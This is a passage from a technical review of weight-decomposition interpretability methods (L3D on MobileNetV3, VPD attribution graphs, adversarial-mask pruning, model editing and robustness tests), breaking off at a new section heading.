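$$y=\gamma\,\frac{x-\mu}{\sigma}+\beta$$

for each channel. In the finished network $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are constants, so the formula just multiplies the channel by one number and adds another. L3D decomposes the learned numbers $\gamma$ and $\beta$ along with the other weights.

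Some blocks in the network also have a residual connection, which adds the block's input to its output. This block doesn't, because its input and output have different numbers of channels. Everything the later layers receive has passed through it, whereas information in a language model can bypass an attention block. The lack of a bypass may make it harder to find weight directions that matter for only a few images.

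### Identifying the block

Chrisman and colleagues write in the main text that they decomposed block 4, but their appendix lists weights from "features.7". The appendix is almost certainly right, because the sizes it lists fit the seventh of the network's eleven blocks. According to *Searching for MobileNetV3*, that block goes from 40 channels to 120 and then to 48, while the fourth goes from 24 to 96 and then to 40. The network is also labeled "MobileNet-v2-small" in an appendix heading, but the listed weights include a squeeze-and-excitation unit, which MobileNetV2 doesn't have.

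### Low-rank subnetworks for convolutions

A convolution's weights have four axes: output channels, input channels, and the height and width of the filter. Chrisman and colleagues again used a Tucker factorization, whose core is about a tenth of the original length along each of the larger axes. The table shows the sizes for the block's main parts.

| Part | Original weights | Core |
|---|---|---|
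| Expansion to 120 channels | 120 × 40 × 1 × 1 | 12 × 4 × 1 × 1 |
| Depthwise filters | 120 × 1 × 5 × 5 | 12 × 1 × 5 × 5 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation, first layer | about 30 × 120 × 1 × 1 | 3 × 12 × 1 × 1 |
| Squeeze-and-excitation, second layer | 120 × about 30 × 1 × 1 | 12 × 3 × 1 × 1 |
| Reduction to 48 channels | 48 × 120 × 1 × 1 | 4 × 12 × 1 × 1 |

The pointwise convolutions are effectively matrices, since their last two axes have length 1. A 12-by-4 core limits a subnetwork's part of the expansion matrix to rank 4. The depthwise core contains twelve 5-by-5 patterns, which a 120-by-12 matrix combines into a separate filter for each channel. This core has 300 numbers and its accompanying matrices have 1,491, so a subnetwork needs 1,791 numbers for the depthwise convolution instead of 3,000.

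The factorization makes less sense for batch normalization. For a list of 120 values, the appendix gives a core of length 12, which needs a 120-by-12 matrix to expand it. This takes 1,452 numbers and can still produce any list of 120 values. If Chrisman and colleagues stored everything this way, each subnetwork needed about 16,000 numbers, compared with about 22,000 weights in the whole block.

### Small photographs and borrowed labels

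Chrisman and colleagues trained L3D on 10,000 images from CIFAR-100 and ranked 10,000 more. CIFAR-100 contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 equally common classes. The network's logits are for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, which only partly match those in CIFAR-100. For example, the network has to classify a photograph of a chair as a "folding chair", a "rocking chair" or another ImageNet class.

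Some CIFAR-100 photographs have no suitable ImageNet label, because CIFAR-100 has five classes of people, including babies and women, and ImageNet has almost none. This might explain why "sunscreen", "face powder", "Band Aid" and "nipple" (the teat of a baby's bottle) keep appearing among the affected logits, since ImageNet's pictures of these products often include skin. A label in the table is therefore not reliable evidence of what the photograph shows.

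The size of the photographs may matter too. MobileNetV3-Small normally receives images of 224 by 224 pixels, and CIFAR-100 photographs are very blurry when enlarged to that size. Without enlargement, the grid would be only 2 by 2 at this block, so most of each 5-by-5 filter would fall outside it. Chrisman and colleagues don't say whether they enlarged the photographs.

### Whales, chairs and yellow fish

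The appendix shows ten top images for each live subnetwork, with the five most affected logits for each image. The table summarises the logits for seven subnetworks.

| Subnetwork | Activation fraction | Most affected logits |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | Killer whale and grey whale for all ten images |
| 13 | 0.02 | Folding chair first for all ten, with rocking chair also listed for seven |
| 33 | 0.02 | Wolves and dogs, polecats, insects, leopards, snakes, dugongs |
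| 48 | 0.11 | A big cat first for all ten |
| 1 | 0.19 | Ticks, spiders and beetles for five; lotion, whiskey jug, face powder, goldfish and furniture among the rest |
| 66 | 0.26 | A wild cat first for nine |
| 12 | 0.33 | Rock beauty first for nine, with goldfish also listed for five |

Subnetworks 2 and 13 are the most convincing. Each CIFAR-100 class makes up 1% of the images, so subnetwork 2's activation fraction of 0.01 is what we would expect if L3D used it only for whales, though this doesn't prove that it does. The theme could also be something other than whales. Subnetwork 2's other logits include yawls (a kind of sailing boat) and mergansers (diving ducks), which suggest open water, as well as badgers and skunks, which share the killer whale's black-and-white colouring.

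Subnetwork 66 affects logits for cats, but L3D keeps it for 26% of images, while leopards, lions and tigers together make up only 3% of CIFAR-100. Nearly nine in ten of the images it is kept for must therefore show something else. The subnetwork may respond to a mottled texture, which is strongest in spotted cats. The logits it affects also include a desert snake and "hen-of-the-woods", a mushroom with ragged grey-brown layers.

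Subnetwork 12 seems more likely to respond to bright yellow than to fish. "Rock beauty", a black and yellow reef fish, is the top label for all but one of its images. The remaining image has "lemon", "spaghetti squash", "orange", "consommé" and "gong", which have little in common except a yellow or orange colour. The activation fraction of 0.33 is also much easier to reconcile with a colour than with one kind of animal. Chrisman and colleagues list colours and backgrounds among the things their subnetworks seem to recognise, along with objects and animal faces.

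Subnetwork 1 has no obvious theme. Half its images show small dark animals, which are hard to connect with furniture and bottles. The bottles may come from the borrowed labels, so the photographs could have more in common than the logits suggest.

### Whether rare subnetworks are clearer

Rarely used subnetworks were almost always easy to interpret in the language model, but this pattern is weaker in the vision network. Subnetworks 2 and 13 fit the pattern, but subnetwork 33 is just as rare as 13 and its list ranges from wolves to ticks. Subnetwork 45, with a fraction of 0.04, combines folding chairs with lizards, cockroaches and vans. Subnetworks 12 and 66 have much clearer lists than expected given their high fractions, though perhaps only because the ten strongest images are unrepresentative.

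The rankings may be part of the problem. For one of the top images of subnetwork 28, the five affected logits are "thresher", "Sussex spaniel", "rotisserie", "fox squirrel" and "redbone" (a reddish hunting dog). The same five appear together for subnetworks 34, 60 and 85. This combination is so odd that it almost certainly comes from a single photograph. If the rankings were unrelated, a given photograph would be in the top ten for an average of only 0.06 subnetworks out of the 60 live ones, so four is far too many for chance.

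That photograph probably has a long gradient, which raises its impact score. Scaling every gradient to the same length, as Rosser did in *Gradient Atoms*, would reduce this effect and might remove some of the images that don't seem to belong.

The five logits stay the same when the subnetwork changes. They may be the classes that already have the highest logits for that photograph, and almost any change to the block would raise or lower them together. If this is common, the affected logits describe the image more than the subnetwork, and we can learn about a subnetwork only from which images are at the top of its list.

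### A lower error from broader parts

The error is 23% of the gradient's length, or about 5% of its squared length, compared with 16% of the squared length for the language model. The error is lower even though the lists are less readable. It measures only how well L3D rebuilds the gradients, and a few directions that contribute to most images can lower it a great deal without corresponding to anything specific.

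The activation fractions suggest that this happened. L3D keeps four of the subnetworks (15, 37, 84 and 92) for 58% to 68% of images, while the highest fraction in the language model was 41%. These four account for about a quarter of the coefficients L3D keeps, and the eight most used account for about 42%. These heavily used subnetworks could be the "scaffolding" that Chrisman and colleagues worry about, computations that nearly every output depends on. The missing residual connection would make such computations more likely in this block. The two errors are also hard to compare because the language model's attention block has about twelve times as many weights.

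### Proposed improvements

Chrisman and colleagues suggest using pixel attribution to make the subnetworks clearer. This would estimate how much each pixel contributes to a subnetwork's coefficient and display the result as a heat map over the image. They think some subnetworks may respond to shapes that are hard to notice in the whole picture. For subnetwork 12, a heat map could show whether the coefficient depends on a fish's outline or on any yellow area. A simpler test would be to change the colours of the photographs and run L3D's ranking again.

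One proposed fix for the dead subnetworks is an auxiliary loss borrowed from research on sparse autoencoders. L3D sets the coefficient of an unselected subnetwork to zero, so it has no effect on the rebuilt gradient and training doesn't improve it. Once a subnetwork stops being selected, it therefore tends to stay dead. The auxiliary loss trains the dead subnetworks to rebuild the part of the gradient that the live ones missed, and those that become useful can then be selected again.

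Chrisman and colleagues expect this to lower the error as well. It could also make the lists clearer, because with 100 live subnetworks the average activation fraction would be 0.1 instead of about 0.17. But adding subnetworks doesn't always produce better ones. In the toy model with six groups of inputs, L3D left two of its eight subnetworks dead, and the other six were correct.

### Other vision networks

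Researchers were splitting the weights of image classifiers before L3D. Braun and colleagues mention work that used non-negative matrix factorization, which builds a matrix by adding pieces that cannot cancel each other. Some of this work also multiplied the weights of adjacent layers, so that one piece could describe a path through both.

More recently, *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) used a method called SITH to analyse the attention heads in the vision transformer of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. For each head, SITH multiplies the two matrices that determine what the head reads and writes, applies singular value decomposition to the product, and matches the resulting directions with named concepts from a large pool. SITH needs no images, but when a matrix has several valid splits, as in the earlier 2-by-2 example, it can't use the network's inputs to choose between them.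 It also can't separate overlapping pieces, because singular value decomposition always chooses orthogonal ones.

Other recent work on vision networks splits activations or related quantities. *FACE* (2025) factors the activations of MobileNetV2, the predecessor of the network in the L3D experiment, into 25 concepts. *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* (2026) decomposes hidden units' contributions to the output. In ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, these contributions were sparser than the activations and a better guide for targeted changes to the network's behaviour.

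As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published an SPD or VPD decomposition of a trained image classifier. The methods that descend from APD have moved from toy models to language models instead. The largest network in Vigouroux and Sharkey's experiments is a language model with 85 million non-embedding weights, and they decomposed it only for chosen inputs. For an image classifier, pointwise convolutions would be a natural place to start, because they are already matrices and VPD could split them into rank-one pieces without any changes to the method.

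## Tracing one predicted token through the parts

A list of top samples describes one part across many inputs, but it doesn't show how parts combine to produce a single output. L3D's affected logits connect a part to an output but leave out the steps between them. For VPD, Bushnaq and colleagues traced those steps by choosing individual predictions and measuring how strongly the subcomponents involved in each prediction affected one another. They drew the result as an attribution graph, whose nodes are subcomponents at particular positions in a text.

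### Measuring one part's effect on another

Each link in the graph runs from a source subcomponent $c'$ to a target $c$ that acts later. Its strength is

$$\text{attr}(c'\to c)=\left(\frac{\partial a_c}{\partial a_{c'}}\right)^{*}a_{c'}\,g_{c'}$$

Here $a$ is the dot product of a subcomponent's reading direction with the incoming activations. The derivative measures how sensitive the target is to the source. Multiplying by $a_{c'}$ makes the link weak when the source is barely active, even if the target is very sensitive to it. Multiplying by the causal importance $g_{c'}$ removes sources that the output doesn't depend on. At the end of the graph, the target is the predicted token.

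The star means that the derivative covers only direct effects. Suppose $A$ has an activation of 2, $B$'s activation is twice $A$'s, and $C$'s activation is $A$'s plus three times $B$'s. Then $B$ is 4 and $C$ is 14. Raising $A$ by 1 raises $C$ by 7, of which 1 is direct and 6 comes through $B$. If all three importances are 1, ordinary derivatives would give attributions of 14 to $A$ and 12 to $B$, a total of 26, although $C$'s activation is only 14.

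Bushnaq and colleagues therefore stop the gradient from passing through any subcomponent other than the source. The attributions to $C$ are then 2 from $A$ and 12 from $B$, for a total of 14. The graph still shows $A$'s indirect effect as a link from $A$ to $B$ and another from $B$ to $C$. A direct link can also skip several layers, because each layer adds its output to a running total that all later layers take as input.

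Link strengths are easiest to compare when the links share a target, because rescaling the target's reading and writing directions can change every attribution into it without changing the network. When Bushnaq and colleagues average attributions over a dataset, they correct for this rescaling by dividing by the target's typical activation.

Like APD's attribution scores, these attributions can be badly wrong when an attention head gives nearly all its attention to one token. They should be more accurate where the target's input is an almost linear sum of earlier outputs, as in the query, key and value matrices. In each feedforward layer, an "up" matrix feeds the neurons and a "down" matrix takes their outputs, so links into a down matrix pass through the neurons.

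Bushnaq and colleagues roughly checked how much the neurons complicate this tracing by measuring how often two subcomponents of an up matrix act strongly on the same neurons at the same position. In the first layer, most pairs interacted little. Many of the exceptions were pairs from the same group of related subcomponents, or pairs that included one of a few subcomponents that interact with almost everything. The second layer had many more interactions. The results are mildly encouraging, but the measure doesn't show how much any interaction changes the output.

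Even accurate attributions would not be a full explanation. They give the strength of each influence but not the function that turns one activation into the next, so nobody could compute the model's output from the graph alone.

### Pruning for one prediction

An average text position uses 205 subcomponents, so even three tokens would give a graph of about 600 nodes. Most of these have nothing to do with any particular prediction. To find the ones that do, Bushnaq and colleagues freeze the subcomponents and search for a new set of causal importances for one text. They start from VPD's own values and minimise

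$$-\ln p(y)+\lambda\sum g^{\,0.3}$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the masked model gives to a chosen token $y$ at a chosen position, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty on importance. VPD's training had to preserve the whole output at every position. This search only has to preserve one token's probability, so many importances fall to zero.

They ran the search in two ways. The simpler version uses the importances as masks, which removes every part with zero importance all at once. The other uses random and adversarial masks, as in VPD's training, so the prediction has to hold under many different partial removals.

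VPD normally limits its adversary by making it use the same masks for different texts. That is impossible with only one text, so here the adversary sets the masks only for subcomponents to which VPD had already assigned at least slight importance on that text. The masks for all the others are random.

### "The princess lost her crown"

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Pruning with adversaries left 150 subcomponents, while pruning without them left six. The table shows the probability of "her" when each set is left unmasked and the rest of the model is masked in different ways.

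| What happens to the other parts | 150 subcomponents | 6 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Complete removal | 1.000 | 0.895 |
| Random masks | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| Adversarial masks | 0.443 | below 0.0005 |

The six subcomponents form two pathways. Four of them carry gender information from "princess" to "lost". Two subcomponents in the first feedforward layer respond to "princess", one in the fourth attention layer's value matrix reads their output, and one in that layer's output matrix writes the result at "lost". The second of these four responds to female names and words about women, but also to text unrelated to gender, perhaps especially scientific writing.

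The other two subcomponents are in the third feedforward layer and respond to the verb "lost". One distinguishes verbs from other uses of the same word. In "I'd like to do something like this", it is causally important on the first "like" but not the second. The other raises the probability of pronouns that can follow a verb. Bushnaq and colleagues call these object pronouns, but the label seems too narrow because "her" in "her crown" is possessive.

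The strongest links in the 150-part graph follow almost the same two pathways. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed only the last subcomponent of the first pathway from the intact model, the top prediction changed from "her" to "his", which is good evidence that this pathway matters in the intact model too.

The six parts also work on a slightly different sentence. With everything else removed, they predict "her" after "The lady lost" with a probability of 0.895, but that probability falls to 0.275 under random masks. A researcher who used only complete removal could easily conclude that these six parts perform the task and that the rest of the model only interferes.

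The adversarial result rules this out. The six parts are enough to raise the probability of "her", but they don't suppress the parts that promote other words. Other parts do that in the intact model, and an adversary can remove them while keeping the parts they suppress. Pruning with random masks alone left 14 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" still fell below 0.0005 under adversarial masks.

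The 150 subcomponents are also an incomplete account, since the adversary can lower the probability from 0.586 to 0.443. The test is also easier for them than for the six, because the search trained their importances against a similar adversary. Bushnaq and colleagues think all 150 probably play some role, because the search would otherwise have removed them, but didn't try to explain the whole graph.

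They also treat unusually good performance as a sign that a small graph is unfaithful, because a faithful one shouldn't predict "her" more confidently than the model does. This argument is weaker than the adversarial test because the search rewards the highest possible probability for "her" rather than a match to the model's original 0.586, and the 150 parts exceed that value by even more than the six do. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative that matches the model's full output at the chosen position, which would remove this incentive.

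### The same sentence with a prince

On "The prince lost his crown", the model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. Adversarial pruning left 160 subcomponents, which gave "his" a probability of 0.383 under adversarial masks. Of the 150 subcomponents in the "princess" graph, 95 appear at the same position in the "prince" graph. These include the pathway that starts from the verb, but the subcomponents that carry femaleness are missing from the "prince" graph. The graphs should differ in this way if the pathways do what Bushnaq and colleagues think they do.

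Pruning without adversaries again gave six subcomponents in two pathways. The four that start from "prince" are less specific to gender than their counterparts for "princess", responding in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that the model predicts male pronouns by default unless something indicates a woman. They found that these six subcomponents also predict "his" after "The princess lost", but this is weak support because the six don't include the pathway for femaleness. The earlier removal is better evidence, because the otherwise intact model switched to "his" without one part of that pathway.

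The two small graphs also kept different pieces of the verb pathway. The graph for "princess" kept two subcomponents from the third layer, and the graph for "prince" kept two from the first layer that feed into the same pathway. Probably several small sets of subcomponents would have been enough in each case, and the search returned one of them, since the model is unlikely to process "lost" so differently in two nearly identical sentences.

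### Closing a bracket

The third example is the text `< u , v >`. After `v`, the model gives `>` a probability of 0.547, so it must use the bracket that opened three tokens earlier. Adversarial pruning left 158 subcomponents. Bushnaq and colleagues then removed some of these from the otherwise intact model, with the results below. The attention rows cover only the subcomponents in the graph, at the position of `v`.

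| What they removed | Probability of `>` |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.547 |
| One subcomponent of the third feedforward layer | 0.243 |
| One subcomponent of the fourth feedforward layer | 0.158 |
| Both of these | 0.046 |
| Output subcomponents of the second attention layer | 0.015 |
| Output subcomponents of the third attention layer | 0.02 |
| Output subcomponents of the fourth attention layer, except one | 0.498 |

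The two feedforward subcomponents had the largest positive attributions to `>`. Without them, the model shifts probability to other symbols such as `)`, so they seem to matter more for choosing the right kind of bracket than for closing one.

Removing the first subcomponent divides the odds of `>` by about 3.8, and removing the second divides them by about 6.4. If the two acted independently, removing both would divide the odds by about 24 and leave a probability of 0.048, close to the measured 0.046. This is slightly surprising, because the graph shows the third-layer subcomponent feeding into the fourth layer as well as acting on the output directly.

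The attention layers bring information from `<` to `v`, apparently in two stages. The second layer attends to `<` partly because it generally attends to recent tokens and partly because it attends to formatting symbols. The information this brings to `v` helps the third layer produce a more specific query, which matches keys at opening brackets and similar symbols. Removing the third layer's output subcomponents raises the probability of `)` from 0.079 to 0.279, so this second stage seems to identify which bracket is open.

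The fourth attention layer matters less, except for one subcomponent in the table. Removing it essentially destroys the prediction, but probably only because the subcomponent keeps later activations at their usual size.

None of the queries seemed to depend on the comma, so Bushnaq and colleagues wondered whether the model would also predict a closing bracket after `u`. It did, with `>` as its top prediction at a probability of 0.119, though it didn't do so directly after the comma. The graph thus led to a correct prediction about the model's behaviour, which is better evidence than a plausible story about the original text.

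Pruning without adversaries left 14 subcomponents, which predict `>` correctly when everything else is removed but fail completely under adversarial masks. An experiment on the larger graph shows even more clearly that testing a graph with everything else removed can mislead. Removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents from the intact model lowers the probability of `>` to 0.015. Removing them from the graph lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, but leaves it at about 1.000 when everything outside the graph is also removed. Adversarial masks tend to lower probabilities anyway, so the close match between 0.021 and 0.015 may be partly luck. But the test with everything else removed plainly gives the wrong answer, because it makes an essential step look unnecessary.

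### What a small circuit can leave out

Many methods for finding circuits learn a mask, remove everything outside it, and check whether the network still performs a task. For example, *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) masks connections between a model's components and reports circuits that leave out more than 99.96% of the connections but still match the full model's performance. The six subcomponents for "princess" and the weight masks of Csordás and colleagues pass the same kind of test.

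Such a test can succeed because the removed parts cancel each other, as in the earlier example where one part adds 3 to a logit and the other subtracts 3. A search that always removes both would classify both as unimportant.

Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that their results cast some doubt on the subnetworks found by most other methods. Their reasoning applies widely, but their direct evidence comes from a few short texts and their own decomposition of one model. They didn't use adversarial masks to test circuits published by other researchers.

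In *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (2026), Jacob Drori independently found similar problems. He tested a pruning method from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025). That paper trains models with most weights set to zero so that their circuits are easier to read. Drori trained small two-layer models of this kind on SimpleStories and pruned them for tasks such as choosing "he" or "she" after "when leo ran to the beach".

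About ten nodes were enough for that task. Drori then changed the correct answers to "is" for male names and "when" for female ones, which makes no sense as English. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The larger circuit suggests that size is somewhat informative, but the model had presumably never learned the nonsense task, so pruning had built a new function out of the model's parts.

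Drori found that an attention head in one of the ordinary pronoun circuits spread its attention evenly, although it focused on the name in the original model. The circuit worked because the only remaining value nodes responded strongly to names and barely to anything else. The six-part "princess" circuit may work the same way, since it has no query or key subcomponents.

In another task, the model had to predict the right pronoun in sentences like "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". All the sentences used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by choosing the gender opposite to the second name. The original model was right 81% of the time even when both names had the same gender, so it wasn't relying on this shortcut. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached a low loss found only the shortcut.

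Drori may have made the problem worse by setting removed nodes to zero. He did this because it gave smaller circuits, but later thought that setting them to their average values might have been more faithful. With average values, the pronoun task would have needed about 100 nodes. A VPD researcher replied that they had seen similar failures when pruning their own graphs and recommended adversarial removal.

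Drori expected attribution graphs to be more faithful than his circuits, because researchers usually don't prune the graphs by directly optimising the model's predictions. The VPD graphs are pruned that way, so his reason doesn't apply to them. Attribution graphs built from transcoders have a different problem. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows in a toy model that these transcoders can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts that gives the same behaviour.

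Small circuits can still be a reasonable guide to where to look first. In the "princess" example, the six subcomponents were almost exactly the strongest parts of the larger graph. Small circuits are much less useful for predicting what happens when someone changes the rest of the model.

### Editing how the model completes emoticons

Bushnaq and colleagues also used the decomposition to change the model by hand. They wanted it to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, so that it would follow the colon in ":)" with "o" instead. Replacing the token that follows every colon wouldn't work, because most colons don't begin emoticons.

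They found six subcomponents in the third layer's down matrix that respond to the first character of an emoticon but respond little or not at all to the same character elsewhere. They edited one of them. They kept its reading direction $v$, so it would still respond in the same places, and replaced its writing direction $u$ with one that raises the logit for "o":

$$W'=W-\Big(u+\alpha\,\frac{u_o}{\|u_o\|}\Big)v^\top$$

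Here $u_o$ is the direction that the model's final matrix associates with "o", and $\alpha$ is the strength of the edit. The minus sign is there because this subcomponent's dot product with the activations is negative on emoticons. With $\alpha=3$ and a dot product of −2, the edited subcomponent writes a vector of length 6 in the direction $u_o$.

The edit raised the probability of "o" as intended. To measure side effects, Bushnaq and colleagues computed the KL divergence between the original and edited models both on the 20 tokens before and after each emoticon and on tokens throughout the dataset where the subcomponent isn't causally important. They compared the edit with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that trains a small low-rank addition to a matrix. They trained LoRA to predict "o" and penalised it for changing other predictions.

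| LoRA training examples | Side effects near emoticons | Side effects across the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | LoRA did better | The hand edit did better |
| 947 | LoRA did better | LoRA did better |

Goodfire's *Paper Summary* reports that the hand edit had similarly low side effects to fine-tuning, but that there was a performance gap. The edit needed no training, while LoRA was clearly better with enough examples. LoRA also had one advantage in the comparison, because Bushnaq and colleagues used the subcomponent itself to find the training examples. Without the decomposition, someone would have had to find and label the emoticons another way.

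Bushnaq and colleagues call the example cherry-picked because they chose emoticons for having a few subcomponents that seemed to deal only with them. They also used the first editing technique they tried. The layer after the edited one may turn the added vector into unwanted changes. They suggest choosing a direction that affects this later layer less, or training a LoRA that can use only the reading or writing directions of chosen subcomponents.

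The experiment shows that the subcomponent's reading direction picks out emoticons well enough for a targeted edit, but it doesn't test what the original writing direction did, because the edit discarded it. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured the probability of "o" only where the subcomponent was active, so the result doesn't show how the edited model handles emoticons that the subcomponent misses.

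## Whether the parts are really there

Bushnaq and colleagues chose the emoticon subcomponent because it looked easy to edit, so their success with it is little evidence about the other 9,971. To find out whether a whole decomposition matches the network's real structure, researchers need tests that cover all the parts. They have run several such tests on VPD, with mixed results, but very few on L3D's decompositions of real networks.

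### Searching harder for damaging masks

VPD is supposed to make the unneeded parts removable in any combination. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the masks that most changed the output on 128 texts of 512 tokens each. Each subcomponent had one value of $r$, shared across all the texts, and each step of the search adjusted these values slightly to change the output more.

| Search steps | KL divergence from the original output |
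|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Random masks on a random selection of the matrices give a divergence of about 0.24. A uniform model, which gives all 50,277 tokens the same probability, would have a divergence of about 8 if the original model is about as uncertain as its loss of 2.71 suggests. After 20 steps of the search, the masked model's text still isn't complete nonsense. After 160 steps, the masked model is much worse than the uniform model because it gives high probability to the wrong tokens. This happens even though the search can only weaken parts that VPD marked as at least partly unneeded.

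Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a good decomposition shouldn't survive every adversarial search, because such a search can also exploit the harmless interference described earlier. They admit that the circuits behind this interference contribute slightly to the output, so a description that omits them is only mostly faithful. They accept this because the description is much shorter and is wrong only for very particular masks on very particular texts. They consider a decomposition robust enough if nobody is likely to hit a damaging combination of mask and text while studying or editing the model.

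This argument justifies some of the fragility in the table, but probably not all of it. All the texts share the same values of $r$, so masks that make the interference add up on one text should usually let it cancel on another. A divergence of 40 averaged over 128 texts therefore suggests a more systematic fault. The adversary may still have adapted to those 128 texts, since it controls nearly 39,000 values. Applying the same masks to new texts would show how much of the damage is general.

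Some of the damage may also come from breaking up real mechanisms. Two subcomponents of one mechanism may cancel on a text that doesn't use it, so removing only one does damage that removing both would not. VPD tests subcomponents separately and groups them only afterwards, which makes its requirement stricter than necessary. Bushnaq and colleagues don't know how much this matters, but they suspect a decomposition could be substantially more robust than theirs. They also call their search method relatively primitive, so a better one might find equally damaging masks in fewer steps.

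### Combining explanations of different texts

Bushnaq and colleagues want robustness mainly so that they can merge explanations of single texts. Robustness to every mask would guarantee that merged explanations work, but merging doesn't require it. Merging only adds complete sets of parts that other texts need, whereas the adversary can keep any fraction of any unneeded part. The decomposition could therefore fail the 320-step search and still allow explanations to be merged.

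The existing results cover only the two extremes. The model's loss is 0.23 above the original when each position keeps only the parts it needs, and 0.01 above when every position keeps all the subcomponents. Merging the explanations of enough texts should therefore work, but only because the result is almost the whole model. How the model would perform with the merged parts for two texts, or for a hundred texts about biology, is unknown. Researchers could measure this by merging the sets and running the model. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest doing something similar in training, by concentrating the adversary on combinations of parts that other texts in the batch need. They say it is unclear whether the present decomposition is robust enough to merge explanations.

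### Giving the method more parts

If the parts were artifacts of the method, their number would probably grow with the number of subcomponents available. Bushnaq and colleagues ran VPD with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents, a range of about 19,000 to 156,000. Each time, between 6,500 and 7,000 stayed alive, and neither the sparsity nor the accuracy changed much. Transcoders used nearly all their entries, whether they had about 4,000 or 32,000.

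The run at the original size is the one with 9,972 live subcomponents, but that figure counts subcomponents with an average causal importance above one in a million, while the lower figure counts those that activate at least once in a million tokens. Since an importance can't exceed 1, any subcomponent that passes the first cutoff should have a nonzero importance on at least one token in a million. The lower figure must therefore leave out some activations, perhaps those with a very low importance.

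The stable count is good evidence that VPD doesn't split its parts simply because it has room to. Bushnaq and colleagues saw the same pattern in every model they decomposed, including toy models and a language model trained on SimpleStories. SPD did split parts when its penalty on importance was too strong. The researchers attribute most of this splitting to SPD letting masks fall slightly below zero, which reverses a part instead of removing it. Most of the splitting disappeared when they prevented this.

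They also compared the directions that the parts write, counting two directions as a match if their cosine similarity was above 0.5. Of the entries in the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% had more than one match in the larger one, as expected if the larger one had split them. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest. But this is weak evidence against splitting, because VPD's parts rarely match closely between runs at all. When Bushnaq and colleagues repeated VPD at one size with different random seeds, the best match for a writing direction had an average cosine similarity of only 0.48. VPD may have found different parts each time, though about the same number of them.

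### Starting from different random seeds

A random seed sets the numbers training starts from. If the network has one correct set of parts, a good method should find it from any seed. To test this, Bushnaq and colleagues took each part from one run, found the most similar part in another run and averaged the cosine similarities. They used five seeds for each method.

| What they compared | Average best similarity |
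|---|---|
| VPD reading directions | 0.52 |
| VPD writing directions | 0.48 |
| VPD subcomponents as whole matrices | 0.28 |
| VPD subcomponents after grouping | 0.32 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.44 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained on the final output | 0.35 |
| Per-layer transcoders trained to imitate each layer | 0.81 |
| Cross-layer transcoders trained to imitate each layer | 0.61 |

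Untrained VPD subcomponents score 0.13 for each direction and 0.01 for whole matrices, so the runs agree far more than chance would explain. Whole matrices score lower than directions because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their reading and writing directions. If both are 0.5, the matrices have a similarity of 0.25. At a similarity of 0.28, a subcomponent shares about 8% of its squared length with its closest counterpart.

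This is one of the weakest results for VPD, although the average could hide large differences between subcomponents. Perhaps a quarter of them return almost exactly and the rest don't return at all, in which case researchers could trust the ones that return. It would also help to compare the texts on which each part matters, since two parts with different weights could still have similar functions.

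Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give these scores. They suggest that neural networks are so degenerate that there may be many equally faithful decompositions instead of one correct set. If so, a researcher who found a subcomponent for emoticons could say that the network can be divided in a way that includes such a part, but not that the network has exactly that part.

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux et al., 2025) also suggests that explanations may not be unique. It lists all the candidate explanations for very small networks that compute logical functions, and finds several circuits that reproduce the same behaviour and several interpretations of the same circuit. The paper suggests that an explanation might not need to be unique if it predicts what the network does and lets people change it. By that standard, VPD's low consistency matters less than its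 fragility under adversarial masks, because that fragility limits how well people can predict the effect of a change.

### Finding the text that doesn't belong

Bushnaq and colleagues tested readability with intruder detection, the odd-one-out test mentioned earlier. To make the intruders less obvious, they chose them from texts where other parts are active about equally often. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time, so a language model judge that recognises the theme for half the parts and guesses for the rest would score 60%.

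VPD scored roughly the same as transcoders trained to imitate each layer, which suggests that its parts are no harder to interpret than the usual alternative, at least in this model and with low importances ignored. But the test measures only whether a set of texts looks coherent, and the theme readers see may not be what activates the part. For example, two query subcomponents in the second attention layer tend to activate just after the first token of a text. The language model that labeled the subcomponents missed this because it saw 30 examples of each and looked for a theme in the words.

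### Misleading top examples

Top examples can also look coherent when the part has a much wider role. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) studied the sentences that most strongly activated single neurons in BERT, an early language model. For many neurons, these sentences shared a clear pattern within one dataset, but often an equally clear and different pattern in another. One neuron seemed to respond to song titles, but its top sentences among 58,645 from a Wikipedia-based question-answering dataset had nothing to do with songs. They recommend using more than one dataset.

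Varied data makes this illusion less likely. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) used examples from the Pile, and its top examples for each neuron came from at least two of the Pile's sources. A pattern that holds in both scientific papers and web pages is more convincing than one that holds only in children's stories. But the paper warns that the illusion can still occur if a neuron reaches its highest values in only one kind of text. VPD's examples also come from the Pile.

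Strong examples can be unrepresentative within a single dataset too. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), written descriptions of dictionary entries scored much lower on random texts than on a mixture of random texts and top examples. Random texts are a harsh test of an entry that is rarely active, and the learned entries still did better than simpler alternatives. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an extreme case, a neuron that responds to images of random noise. A program that generates the "ideal" image for this neuron may produce a plain grey square, which looks nothing like the images that usually activate it.

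### Running the same analysis on random networks

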